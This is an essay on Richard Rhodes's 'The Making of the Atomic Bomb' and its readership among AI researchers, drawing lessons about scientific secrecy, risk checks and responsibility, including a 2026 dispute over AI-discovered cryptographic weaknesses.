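# Richard Rhodes's "The Making of the Atomic Bomb" as a guide for AI researchers

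## The book and its readers in AI

*The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, by the American journalist Richard Rhodes, is a history of nuclear physics and the first atomic weapons. Simon & Schuster published the 886-page book in 1986. It begins in the physics laboratories of the early twentieth century and ends shortly after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. It won the Pulitzer Prize for General Nonfiction, a National Book Award and a National Book Critics Circle Award, and it remains a standard account of its subject. Since about 2023 it has drawn new interest from people who build artificial intelligence or worry about its dangers. Many of them see parallels to their own work in the book and look to it for lessons about secrecy and about what scientists owe the world when their research may change it.

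### From the chain reaction to Nagasaki

Rhodes had published fiction and worked as an independent journalist, and his scientific training amounted to one course at Yale that he remembered as "Physics for Poets". But he found the early papers in nuclear physics clear enough to follow. He also relied on memoirs, oral histories from the American Institute of Physics, and interviews with and letters from 21 participants. He quotes at length, so much of the book is in the physicists' own words. I. I. Rabi, a Nobel laureate who had been close to the wartime work, called the book an epic worthy of Milton. Some historians liked it less and thought that vivid scenes crowded out analysis.

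William Higinbotham estimated in *More Than a History of the Bomb*, his review for The Scientist, that almost half the book covers research done before work on the bomb began, from the Curies to the discovery of fission (the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus by a neutron).

The story begins in London in 1933, when Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, conceived the nuclear chain reaction. He reasoned that if a neutron could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, each of those could break up another nucleus, and the energy would multiply. He did not know which element would sustain such a reaction.

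In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were bombarding uranium with neutrons in Berlin, hoping to make a new element, when they found elements from halfway down the periodic table in the solution. Baffled, they wrote to Lise Meitner, a physicist and former colleague who had escaped to Sweden. Rhodes later held the letter in Berlin and cried. Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the explanation on a walk, using the Danish theorist Niels Bohr's model of the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Rhodes likes to picture the nucleus as a wobbly balloon full of water. A neutron that drifts into a uranium nucleus makes it wobble harder. Sometimes the nucleus stretches into a dumbbell shape, and the electric repulsion between its protons drives the two ends apart.

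Rhodes explained the nuclear chain reaction to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a May 2023 interview, *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*. One fission leads to two, two to four, and so on, and after about 80 generations the explosion can wreck a city. Eighty doublings turn one splitting nucleus into roughly 10²⁴, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had prepared, telling President Roosevelt that physicists would almost certainly soon be able to start a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium. The United States, with British help, committed its industry to the work three years later. The Manhattan Project began in earnest in September 1942, when Leslie Groves, an imperious general in the Army Corps of Engineers, took charge. On 2 December 1942 the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first nuclear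 reactor, in Chicago. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory that developed the bombs. His staff included Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born theorist who was already preoccupied with the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

The first detonation of a nuclear weapon, a test code-named Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945 (Ross, 2025, *We're Still Living With the Decisions Made During the Trinity Tests*). American aircraft dropped a bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki three days later.

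### Who reads it

Rhodes did not know that his book had become a "cult classic in AI" until Patel told him. Patel had picked up the book because people working in AI recommended it to him.

In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, published in The New York Times in July 2023, Kevin Roose described the weeks he had spent inside Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose. Some employees compared themselves to modern-day Oppenheimers, weighing moral choices about a technology that could alter the course of history. Roose noted in parentheses that Rhodes's book was popular among them. Nine days later, Charlie Warzel described in The Atlantic a generation of AI researchers who treat the book like a Bible.

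The timing may explain some of the interest in the book. Christopher Nolan's film about Oppenheimer opened that same month, and many people with no interest in AI were reading about Los Alamos. Hundreds of AI experts had also just signed an open letter that listed the risks of AI alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons, so people were already making the comparison. But the recommendations that reached Patel came before the film, and the habit has continued since.

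At Anthropic, interest in the book has if anything grown stronger. Cory Weinberg of The Information reported in August 2026 that it had become essential reading for the company's employees and for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who counts it among his favourites and recommends it to others. The staff book club ordered 100 copies, and late in 2025 Rhodes, who has never met Amodei, travelled with his wife from Seattle to San Francisco to speak to its members. He offered them a calmer view of new technologies than many of them hold.

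Anthropic had 160 employees when Roose visited, so a hundred copies would have been enough for most of them. By the time of Rhodes's talk the company was many times larger, and the order is better evidence that it had a group of keen readers than that every employee had a copy.

Amodei's reading of the book is unusual in that he identifies with Szilard. Emily Chang asked him in Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer. In the shorter broadcast version, Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he chose Szilard instead and stressed the need for checks and balances in the development of AI. Szilard's biographer William Lanouette said in a 2014 interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation that so few people know of Szilard's legacy because his work ranged over too many fields and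 he was too far ahead of his time. Rhodes puts Szilard at the centre of the story, so someone who names him as a model has quite possibly learned about him from the book.

Szilard probably appeals to Amodei because he thought of the chain reaction before anyone else and then fought to keep it under human control. After Germany's surrender he tried to curb the use of the weapon whose development he had helped to start. Amodei worked early on the methods behind today's AI models and has warned about them for years; he puts the chance of a civilisational collapse at 10 to 25 per cent. The comparison is weaker on power, because Szilard worked inside the Manhattan Project without running it and had to argue his case to the people who did. Amodei's position is closer to Oppenheimer's, or even Groves's, since he heads a frontier lab, one of the handful of companies that train the most capable AI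 models, and has a large say in what it builds and releases.

There is less evidence about the book's readers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who later went to work there, read the book on holiday in 2023 because he had heard great things about it, and thought it lived up to them. That August he posted his notes, *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), on Windows on Theory, a blog about theoretical computer science. He wrote them before he joined OpenAI, so they are evidence of the book's reputation among computer scientists more than of any custom at the company.

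Before reading the book, Barak, an AI researcher, knew that the Manhattan Project was big but not how big. It cost $2 billion, almost 1 per cent of US GDP at the time, and employed more than 100,000 workers. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent the project 15,000 tons of silver for one of its separation plants. Barak attributed most of the expense to haste. The project's leaders pursued every approach at once, so that if two failed they could still go ahead with the third. After the war, other countries built the bomb far more cheaply. Barak concluded that the cost of a given advance falls steeply with time and that what was once impossible becomes inevitable, and he expected AI to follow the same pattern.

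Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did more to spread the comparison with his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which predicted, and in part promoted, a new Manhattan Project for AI. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits the essay with some of the recent popularity of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. The post instead recommends *Dark Sun* (1995), Rhodes's sequel about the hydrogen bomb and Soviet espionage. It argues that the sequel is closer to the present, when America already has the new technology, is scaling it up, and faces a communist rival that wants its secrets.

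People who work on rules for AI rather than on the models also tend to focus on different parts of the story. *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone in AI governance, says developers will enjoy the science and engineering, but its writer got the most from the last few chapters, where scientists and policymakers begin to grapple with what the weapon means for world politics.

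This evidence comes from a few reporters, who gathered impressions mainly at one company, and a few readers who wrote about themselves. It is enough to establish that the book circulates and that senior people take it seriously, but not that it has changed what anyone does. Weinberg mentions, for instance, that Amodei wrote early memos at OpenAI on computers with no internet connection, for fear of hackers, and that he worried about being kidnapped on a visit to China. Such caution suggests that he thought he held dangerous secrets, but Weinberg does not trace it to Rhodes, and Amodei could have been just as cautious without reading the book.

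### Why they see themselves in it

Patel began explaining the book's appeal to AI researchers by telling Rhodes that both fields had an early hint of what was possible. Szilard noticed that a chain reaction was possible years before anyone could make one, and researchers in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, noticed that a neural network can in principle teach itself any function. In both cases, the people who took the hint seriously could see far ahead, while everyone else treated it as a curiosity.

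Several of Anthropic's founders had studied scaling laws. Roose explains that these mathematical relationships let researchers predict how capable a model will be from the amount of data and processing power used to train it. In 2023 people in the field were extrapolating from these laws, and by Patel's account they thought two more orders of magnitude might bring something like human-level intelligence.

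The arithmetic of a chain reaction helps to explain why it interests these readers. In a reaction that doubles 80 times, the last generation releases half of the energy. Ten generations before the end, less than a thousandth has come out, and an observer could reasonably think the reaction had fizzled. Amodei described his career to Bloomberg in much the same way. He said that on a smooth exponential nothing seems to happen for a long time, and then it "goes crazy". He had watched the graph and expected Anthropic to lead the industry in revenue at about the time it did.

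The physicists also had the experience of being few and early. Rhodes told Patel that there were only about a thousand physicists in the world in 1900. Even in 1937, Luis Alvarez, who was at Berkeley with a new doctorate in physics, told people at cocktail parties that his degree was in chemistry to avoid explaining what physics was. Two years later, he was getting a haircut when he learned of fission, and he ran to his laboratory with half his hair cut. One of Oppenheimer's students recalled that within a week there was a rough drawing of a bomb on Oppenheimer's blackboard.

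AI researchers have similar memories. Amodei told Bloomberg that few people believed his group at OpenAI when it argued for simply making models bigger. Even fewer shared the worry about the dangers. One well-known researcher had compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars, and Roose wrote in 2023 that such worries had been fringe only a few years before.

The book also shows a small minority being proved right. Barak observed that the American government approved the project largely on the basis of pen-and-paper calculations, before anyone had demonstrated a chain reaction and while uranium-235 and plutonium existed only in minute quantities. That precedent is encouraging for researchers who base their forecasts on extrapolated curves.

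Readers also choose this comparison knowing how the story ends. Patel guessed that AI people must think of themselves as being at about page 400, near the middle of the book, where a discovery in physics is turning into a government programme. The physicists of 1942 could not place themselves in the story this way, because they did not know whether the bomb would work or whether Germany would have one first.

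## Secrecy: the fission papers of 1939–40 and the ignition check of 1942

Nuclear physicists began to withhold results before any government asked them to. Leo Szilard started the practice by keeping quiet about the chain reaction from 1933. In 1936 he gave his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty because only a government office could keep it secret.

### The vote in New York

Fission was public from the start, as Rhodes pointed out to Patel. The news ran first in a German journal, then in *Nature*, and then in newspapers around the world. When it reached Szilard in January 1939, he saw that uranium might release the neutrons he needed for a chain reaction, and that others would soon see this too. He meant to warn Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, but a bad cold delayed him. Only two people had thought of the chain reaction in the previous six years. The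 philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), which draws heavily on Rhodes, that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer now all thought of it within about a week.

Szilard found Fermi and asked him to keep quiet. Both men wanted to be conservative but meant opposite things by it. Fermi meant playing down a chain reaction that might never happen, while Szilard meant assuming that it would happen and taking precautions. Fermi used the word as scientists ordinarily do, since a careful researcher does not announce a revolutionary result on thin evidence. Szilard was thinking like a safety engineer. Ord reports the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers made the "conservative" assumption that progress would not outrun expectations and safety specialists made the "conservative" assumption that it would.

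In March 1939 Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller met to decide whether to publish their papers on the chain reaction in the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Teller opposed publication, but Fermi favored it. After a long discussion Fermi said that this was, after all, a democracy, and that he would abide by the majority's wish. Ord admires this deference to the majority as a way to avoid what he and others call the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can release a result alone, the person most optimistic about it effectively decides for everyone, so release happens too often even when they all mean well.

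But this vote bound only three people. Szilard had also appealed to Joliot-Curie's team, who published in *Nature* on 18 March and again on 22 April. The second paper reported how many neutrons fission had been measured to release, which was enough for a chain reaction. On 29 April The New York Times ran an article on the possibility of enormous fission explosions. The same day, Germans held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret war office project followed at once.

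Szilard had more success over the next year. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner, who knew Szilard's reputation for worrying about secrecy, sent him a letter written for the *Physical Review* and asked whether to hold it back. Turner had worked out how to get explosive power from uranium-238, the common form of uranium, by turning it into a new element. Szilard saw that chemists could also separate the new element, later named plutonium, from the uranium around it. They could not do that with uranium-235, the rare form that a uranium bomb needs, because it is chemically identical to the common form. Turner agreed to delay publishing the letter.

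### What silence bought

The usual argument for Szilard's policy concerns graphite. German physicists mismeasured its neutron absorption, perhaps because their samples were impure, and ruled it out as a moderator. That left them with heavy water, which came mainly from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. According to this argument, if Fermi had published his graphite measurements, the Germans would have caught their mistake and built reactors with a material they could make in Germany.

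Soviet physicists, however, published an accurate measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, which the Germans do not seem to have noticed. Ord still thinks Fermi's silence probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water, but he concedes that publication might not have helped them. According to the historian Mark Walker, a German physicist did trace the bad result to impurities, but army officials decided that graphite of the necessary purity would cost too much when heavy water was available. If so, the Germans would have learned little from Fermi's paper.

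The German project also had problems that American papers could not have caused or fixed. Ord cites the historian Horst Kant, who found that the Germans arranged uranium and moderator mostly in layers and did not try the much more efficient lattice of separate lumps until February 1945. By April 1942, three months before the Americans, the Germans had a reactor experiment that produced more neutrons than it absorbed. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, realised after the war that this had been the moment to ask for a vast expansion. The physicists did not argue for one, an accident wrecked their prototype, and the work lost its priority.

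Withholding Turner's letter did not keep the idea of plutonium from Germany either, since German physicists worked it out themselves by July 1940. The suppression may have mattered more in Moscow, where scientists learned of plutonium only in 1943, from spies. Even there the evidence is mixed, because Edwin McMillan's group at Berkeley had published its discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, in 1940. The paper dismayed colleagues who saw its implications, but Soviet physicists overlooked it for three years.

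The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is a better candidate for the secret that mattered, and Szilard had no part in keeping it. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate that a uranium explosive would need 44 tons of material, or 13 tons inside a shell that reflected neutrons back. No aircraft could carry that. In February 1940 two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, redid the calculation for nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons and got "something like a pound or two". The figure was much too low (the Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but it made a bomb look practical. They put it in a secret memorandum to the British government instead of a journal. Kant's research suggests that the Germans never considered a fast-neutron bomb, and Rhodes told Patel that they never really worked out how much material one would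 need. We can't know what they would have done with the answer, but they lacked it and apparently did not find it on their own, as they had the idea of plutonium.

### What it cost

Secrecy can also slow the side that keeps the secret. The memorandum led to a British committee, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was practical and would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The British sent a copy to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. They had spent two years thinking about slow neutrons, but a bomb that relied on those would have fizzled. Eventually Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley about the results, and the two of them pressed the case in Washington. Briggs's poor management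 explains much of the delay, but if the findings had been published, as in ordinary science, his physicists would have read them without him.

By then the Soviets had them too. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. Ord thinks the summary arrived at about the same time as American scientists learned of the work, perhaps slightly earlier.

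Soviet scientists noticed that the names of leading American physicists and chemists had vanished from the journals and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. Ord doubts that the Americans could have avoided this. Careful censorship also gave away information after the war. The American government published an official account, the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945 to mark out what scientists could safely discuss. One sentence in the first version mentioned reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Censors removed that sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned which problem the Americans had wanted to hide.

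Most of what the Soviets learned about the Allied work came from spies. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, noted in 1944 that his latest batch of stolen documents was about 3,000 pages long. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, passed on a detailed design for the implosion bomb, which uses shaped explosives to crush a ball of plutonium. Soviet physicists had believed that a reactor needed enriched uranium, because they had considered only an even mixture of fuel and moderator. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, and the Soviets worked out the lattice arrangement almost at once. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Rhodes favours two, mainly because of the early news about plutonium.

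In his notes for Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak describes the project as hidden from the public but known to America's adversaries. He says secrecy failed to hide the fact that a bomb was being built, but technical details such as implosion were worth stealing. He also thinks secrecy sped up the arms race after the war, because the Americans knew little about Soviet progress and those who wanted a hydrogen bomb could win the argument with inflated estimates of that progress.

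### How long a lead lasts

Ord concludes from the spying that AI safety research has to happen alongside the research that makes AI more capable. Some people had suggested that a developer could build powerful AI first, then stop to work on safety and control shortly before its systems reached general intelligence. Ord replies that even a company with security as good as Los Alamos's should expect its key ideas to leak within roughly two months to two years, so its rivals would be close behind by then and it would have almost no lead left for safety work.

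Ord's main objection to his own argument is that only the Soviets spied this well. They had built their networks before the war, and communism gave them sympathisers in the right places; one former student estimated that about 150 people at Cambridge belonged to communist cells. The Soviet Union was also an American ally, which made passing on documents feel less like treason. The Americans and British, who feared a German bomb above all, did surprisingly little spying on the German project. Ord accepts that the objection has force but guesses that spying will still work for those who choose to do it. He suggests that a belief in open technology could lead people to leak secrets, as communism did.

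Another difficulty is that a leaked idea takes time to turn into a weapon, as Ord's own dates show. Moscow had a very detailed account of the implosion bomb by October 1945 but did not test one until 1949, partly because it was short of uranium. Four years would have been ample time for some kinds of safety work. A thief who took an AI training method would still need chips and data centres, but one who copied a finished model would need far less. Ord's advice still holds in both cases, because a company cannot know in advance which kind of theft it will suffer, or when.

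### The ignition check

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer and Teller led a small group of theorists in a study of the hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion would set off fusion in a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller pointed out that either kind of bomb would produce heat never before seen on Earth. That heat might cause nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the oceans to fuse, and the reaction might spread until it burned the whole planet. A single test by either Germany or the United States could start it.

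Oppenheimer took the idea seriously, though some of the group did not, and he told his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Compton recalled thinking that ignition would be "the ultimate catastrophe", and that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run such a risk.

The theorists rechecked their calculations. A fusion reaction can spread only if the fusing nuclei release energy faster than the hot gas around them loses it, chiefly as radiation. They found that the gas would lose energy faster, and that Teller had got his alarming result by making assumptions that were very conservative in Szilard's sense. Everyone, including Teller, accepted the new figures.

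Ord credits the theorists for checking at all, but he thinks they did so under bad conditions. Wartime secrecy ruled out the external review that an ordinary journal article would get, even though the world depended on the calculation. The theorists also badly wanted the bomb to be possible. Ord would have set up one team to argue as strongly as possible against going ahead and another to redo the analysis from scratch. He also doubts that a few scientists from one country had the right to settle the question for everyone else.

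Ord supports his doubts with the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The scientists at Los Alamos expected this hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons. They assumed that only the lighter of the two forms of lithium in its fuel, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion. Lithium-7 contributed even more, and the bomb was about three times as powerful as predicted, spreading fallout over a much larger area than planned. Ord would want the chance of a serious error in the ignition check to be below 1 per cent. Yet much the same community made a serious error on a similar problem 12 years later, when it knew more and had spent longer on the work.

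The two calculations had different purposes, which weakens the comparison somewhat. Bravo's designers needed an accurate yield, while the theorists of 1942 needed only to show that conditions would stay below the threshold for ignition. With enough margin, that conclusion can hold despite a threefold error. But an overlooked reaction could use up the margin, and an independent team might have caught the mistake.

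Popular accounts often give the odds of igniting the atmosphere as three in a million. The number comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine article in 1959. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the risk had been greater than three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly below that. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier recollection that he would accept no chance at all. Hans Bethe, one of the theorists who did the work, always said there had been no real probability to calculate because the reaction was impossible.

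In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three of his students drew on this number when they proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans would lose control of a very powerful AI system. Tegmark put it above 90 per cent. He argued that if several companies calculated the figure and agreed on it, governments would find the will to set international safety rules.

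The request is reasonable, but nobody has the equations to meet it. Bethe and his colleagues could compare the energy going into a reaction with the energy leaking out. Barak complained in 2023 that AI offers no such basis for calculation, and that some forecasts of the form "X per cent likelihood of outcome Y" were "cargo cult science". Ord's worry would also apply to a company that calculated its own constant, because its scientists would have strong reasons to find the risk small. His second team would be at least as useful here as it would have been in 1942.

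### The cryptography disclosure of 2026

AI companies now have a similar publication dispute. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and should also withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

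They had been far more open in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, which probably explains the difference.

Outsiders noticed the later silence, much as Soviet physicists had noticed the missing names. In October, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) pointed out that none of the 376 mathematical papers OpenAI had just released dealt with cryptography. By December, according to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), rumours that companies were withholding cryptographic discoveries, many of them unfounded, had been circulating for some time.

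The government had known since the summer. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about their progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work and asked the companies to pause it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. A day later Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cited a Reuters report that all three had paused. The agency may also require security clearances for such research and a first look at the findings. The Reuters story, which also ran as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two unnamed people.

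Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts half of this policy in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people come to trust codes that survive open attack, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the events of 1939 support her second argument. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument with approval in their statement, which does not mention a pause.

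In 1939 three physicists made the decision on their own, and physicists in Paris overruled them within days. In 2026 two companies decided jointly with the American government, which gives the decision more authority in the United States but no more elsewhere. The companies acknowledge that labs in other countries are also doing research.

The companies also had a better reason to speak than Szilard did, because the owners of vulnerable systems can replace their cryptography if warned in time, whereas Szilard could offer the public no defence against a bomb. The warning does help rivals, though. Ord considers the fact that a bomb was feasible one of the most valuable secrets of the war, and the Soviets expanded their programme as soon as Hiroshima proved it. Likewise, anyone looking for weaknesses in today's cryptography now knows that there are some to find, but the companies could hardly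 have withheld that and still persuaded people to switch.

Checking the claims is easier in principle than it was in 1942. A post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that when an attack breaks a scheme outright, its discoverers can release the code and let anyone run it against a weakened version. Subtler results may need a machine-checked proof, and human experts still have to make sure that it proves the right statement. Outsiders can't do any of these checks while the methods stay secret, so for now they have to trust the assurance that there is no immediate threat. The National Security Agency is better placed to judge, but its job includes breaking codes, and it has its own reasons to want the first look.

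## Responsibility: why the physicists built the bomb and how they tried to limit its use

Szilard, who worked hardest to keep the chain reaction out of print, also did more than anyone to interest the American government in a bomb. Both times he feared that Germany would get one first. Many of his colleagues joined the Manhattan Project for that reason, with a fair idea of what the weapon would do. For his essay *Why would anyone build it?* (November 2026), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita searched Rhodes's book for the physicists' reasons, to understand why people at frontier labs keep working on something they think might destroy civilisation. The main reasons he found were that somebody was bound to build the bomb and that the enemy might do it first.

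### Somebody was bound to build it

Rhodes makes the case for inevitability in his foreword to the book's 25th anniversary edition. Fission was older than the Earth, he writes, and physicists had finally built the instruments to find it. He rejects the idea that they made a Faustian bargain or that noble scientists could have hidden some evil machinery from the generals. He argues that nobody can choose to have only harmless knowledge, because "the scientific method doesn't filter for benevolence". Oppenheimer similarly said that people find the deep things in science because it was possible to find them.

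In the spring of 1941, James Chadwick, the British physicist who discovered the neutron, concluded that other countries would soon have the same ideas about a bomb and that one of them would act. The thought kept him awake, and he started taking sleeping pills. In 1969 he told an interviewer that he didn't think he had missed a night of them in 28 years. He became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project in 1943.

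Patel asked Rhodes whether anyone would have bothered to build a bomb without the Second World War. Rhodes said he had wondered about that for years and had come to think the bomb was "essentially inevitable", though perhaps it would have taken longer. Once the news of fission was out, scientists in every country with roughly the necessary industry began thinking about a bomb, even in Japan. The war, and above all the fear of Germany, made the work urgent.

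Tallarita observes that if the bomb was inevitable, there is no point in asking whether anyone should have built it. But Rhodes's answer leaves the date open, and the date mattered a great deal because Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test and Japan a month after it. A bomb that arrived a year later would probably have missed the war. Ord thinks individuals may have moved the timetable by a year or more, and he considers it very unlikely that the Americans could have finished during the war without British help. Inevitability is a good argument about the knowledge, and perhaps about the weapon in the long run, but it doesn't settle whether a physicist in 1944 should have helped finish a bomb by the following summer.

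### The German bomb

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls argued from the start that a bomb was needed because a rival might build one. In the secret *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they estimated how little uranium-235 a bomb would need and called the weapon "practically irresistible". They also warned that the wind would spread radioactive material, so Britain could probably not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country".

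They wanted Britain to make it anyway, because Germany might be developing the same weapon. No shelter would protect people from it, so they thought the best reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb. They wanted production to start as soon as possible, even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb. Frisch later said he had pursued the idea rather than keeping quiet because Britain was at war, the idea was reasonably obvious, and some German scientists had very probably had it too. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* recounts that the two men also thought it vital that no rumour of their memorandum get out, in case nobody in Germany had thought of such a bomb.

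The argument depends on three premises: the enemy is building the weapon, having it first will prevent the harm, and the builders will stop if the enemy turns out not to be building it.

The physicists had good reason to believe that Germany, where chemists had discovered fission, was working on a bomb. Germany could also afford one, since according to Ord it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But it lacked scientists. Fourteen physicists and chemists who had won or would win Nobel prizes left soon after Hitler came to power. Rhodes told Patel that the Allies could find out how far the Germans had got only through a spy or a mole, and they had neither.

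An essay opposing a Manhattan Project for AI, published on the progressive news site Common Dreams, objects that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the American project was under way. That is right in hindsight, but the people who joined in 1942 could not have known it. Ord thinks racing Germany was reasonable, though he notes that signs of the American work slightly accelerated the German programme.

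It is harder to judge whether having the bomb first would have prevented the harm. The counter-threat that Frisch and Peierls had in mind required Britain to have a bomb, but not necessarily the first one. Rhodes described a stronger fear to Patel, that whoever built the first bomb could stop every other country from making one and so dominate the world. Nobody learned whether either idea would have worked against Hitler, because Germany surrendered before anyone had a bomb. By the time the Americans had one, there was no German bomb to deter, but they were still at war with Japan and used the bomb there, killing Japanese civilians.

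Einstein, whose signature helped start the American effort, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

### Rotblat leaves

When Patel asked why more of the physicists had not quit once Germany was clearly nowhere near a bomb, Rhodes replied that only one had: Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British mission. As Rhodes told it, Rotblat left in May 1945 when he heard of Germany's defeat.

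Rotblat himself gave an earlier date. In an account that the biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes, he says he felt from the beginning that his presence was not really justified, but he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had abandoned their project long before, he resigned and went back to England. His 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the introduction to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* give the same date. The museum and John Holdren, in *Retrospective*, his obituary of Rotblat for Science, call him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

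The correction makes his decision more striking. Rotblat left because of intelligence about the German project, months before the war in Europe ended in May 1945. Some of his colleagues may not have heard that news as early as he did, but none of them followed him even in May, when they all knew that the original reason for the work had gone.

In the 1985 essay Rotblat reported the reasons his colleagues had given him for continuing. The most common was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all three groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no scruples and were content to let others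 decide. He was writing forty years later and, having left the project, was hardly neutral. Still, none of the reasons he lists involves Germany, which suggests that the physicists had found other reasons to continue by the time the German threat disappeared.

Rhodes answered Patel by talking about Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian theorist who stayed at Los Alamos. Weisskopf remembered physics before the war as almost a spiritual quest, and Los Alamos as "the darkest part of our science".

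Rotblat's departure could not have changed many minds, because he was not free to explain it. General Groves, afraid that Rotblat would talk, threatened him with prison. Rotblat agreed to tell his colleagues that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

### Appeals from inside

Other scientists stayed and tried to influence what the government did with the bomb. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had told Roosevelt that British scientists advised on how to use the weapon as well as how to make it. Roosevelt did not want that in America. He reserved policy for a small political committee, and Bush told the scientists to stick to making the bomb. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because the scientists did much of the most insightful thinking about atomic policy while the politicians spent very little time on it. He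 would have commissioned written advice from the scientists and left the government free to ignore it.

After escaping from Denmark in 1943, Niels Bohr argued that the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and include the Soviets in a system of international control. He believed there would otherwise be an arms race. Bohr was famous enough to put his case directly to both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944. That September, the two leaders signed a note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, rejecting the proposal and ordering inquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Roosevelt was less convinced than Ord's account suggests, in which Bohr won him over and Churchill then blocked the plan.

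Ord argues that with hindsight there was little to lose, since Soviet spies were already sending the secrets to Moscow. He is less sure that the plan would have prevented the Cold War, or that it was wise given what the Allies knew at the time. Stalin could have accepted the gesture and built his own bomb anyway.

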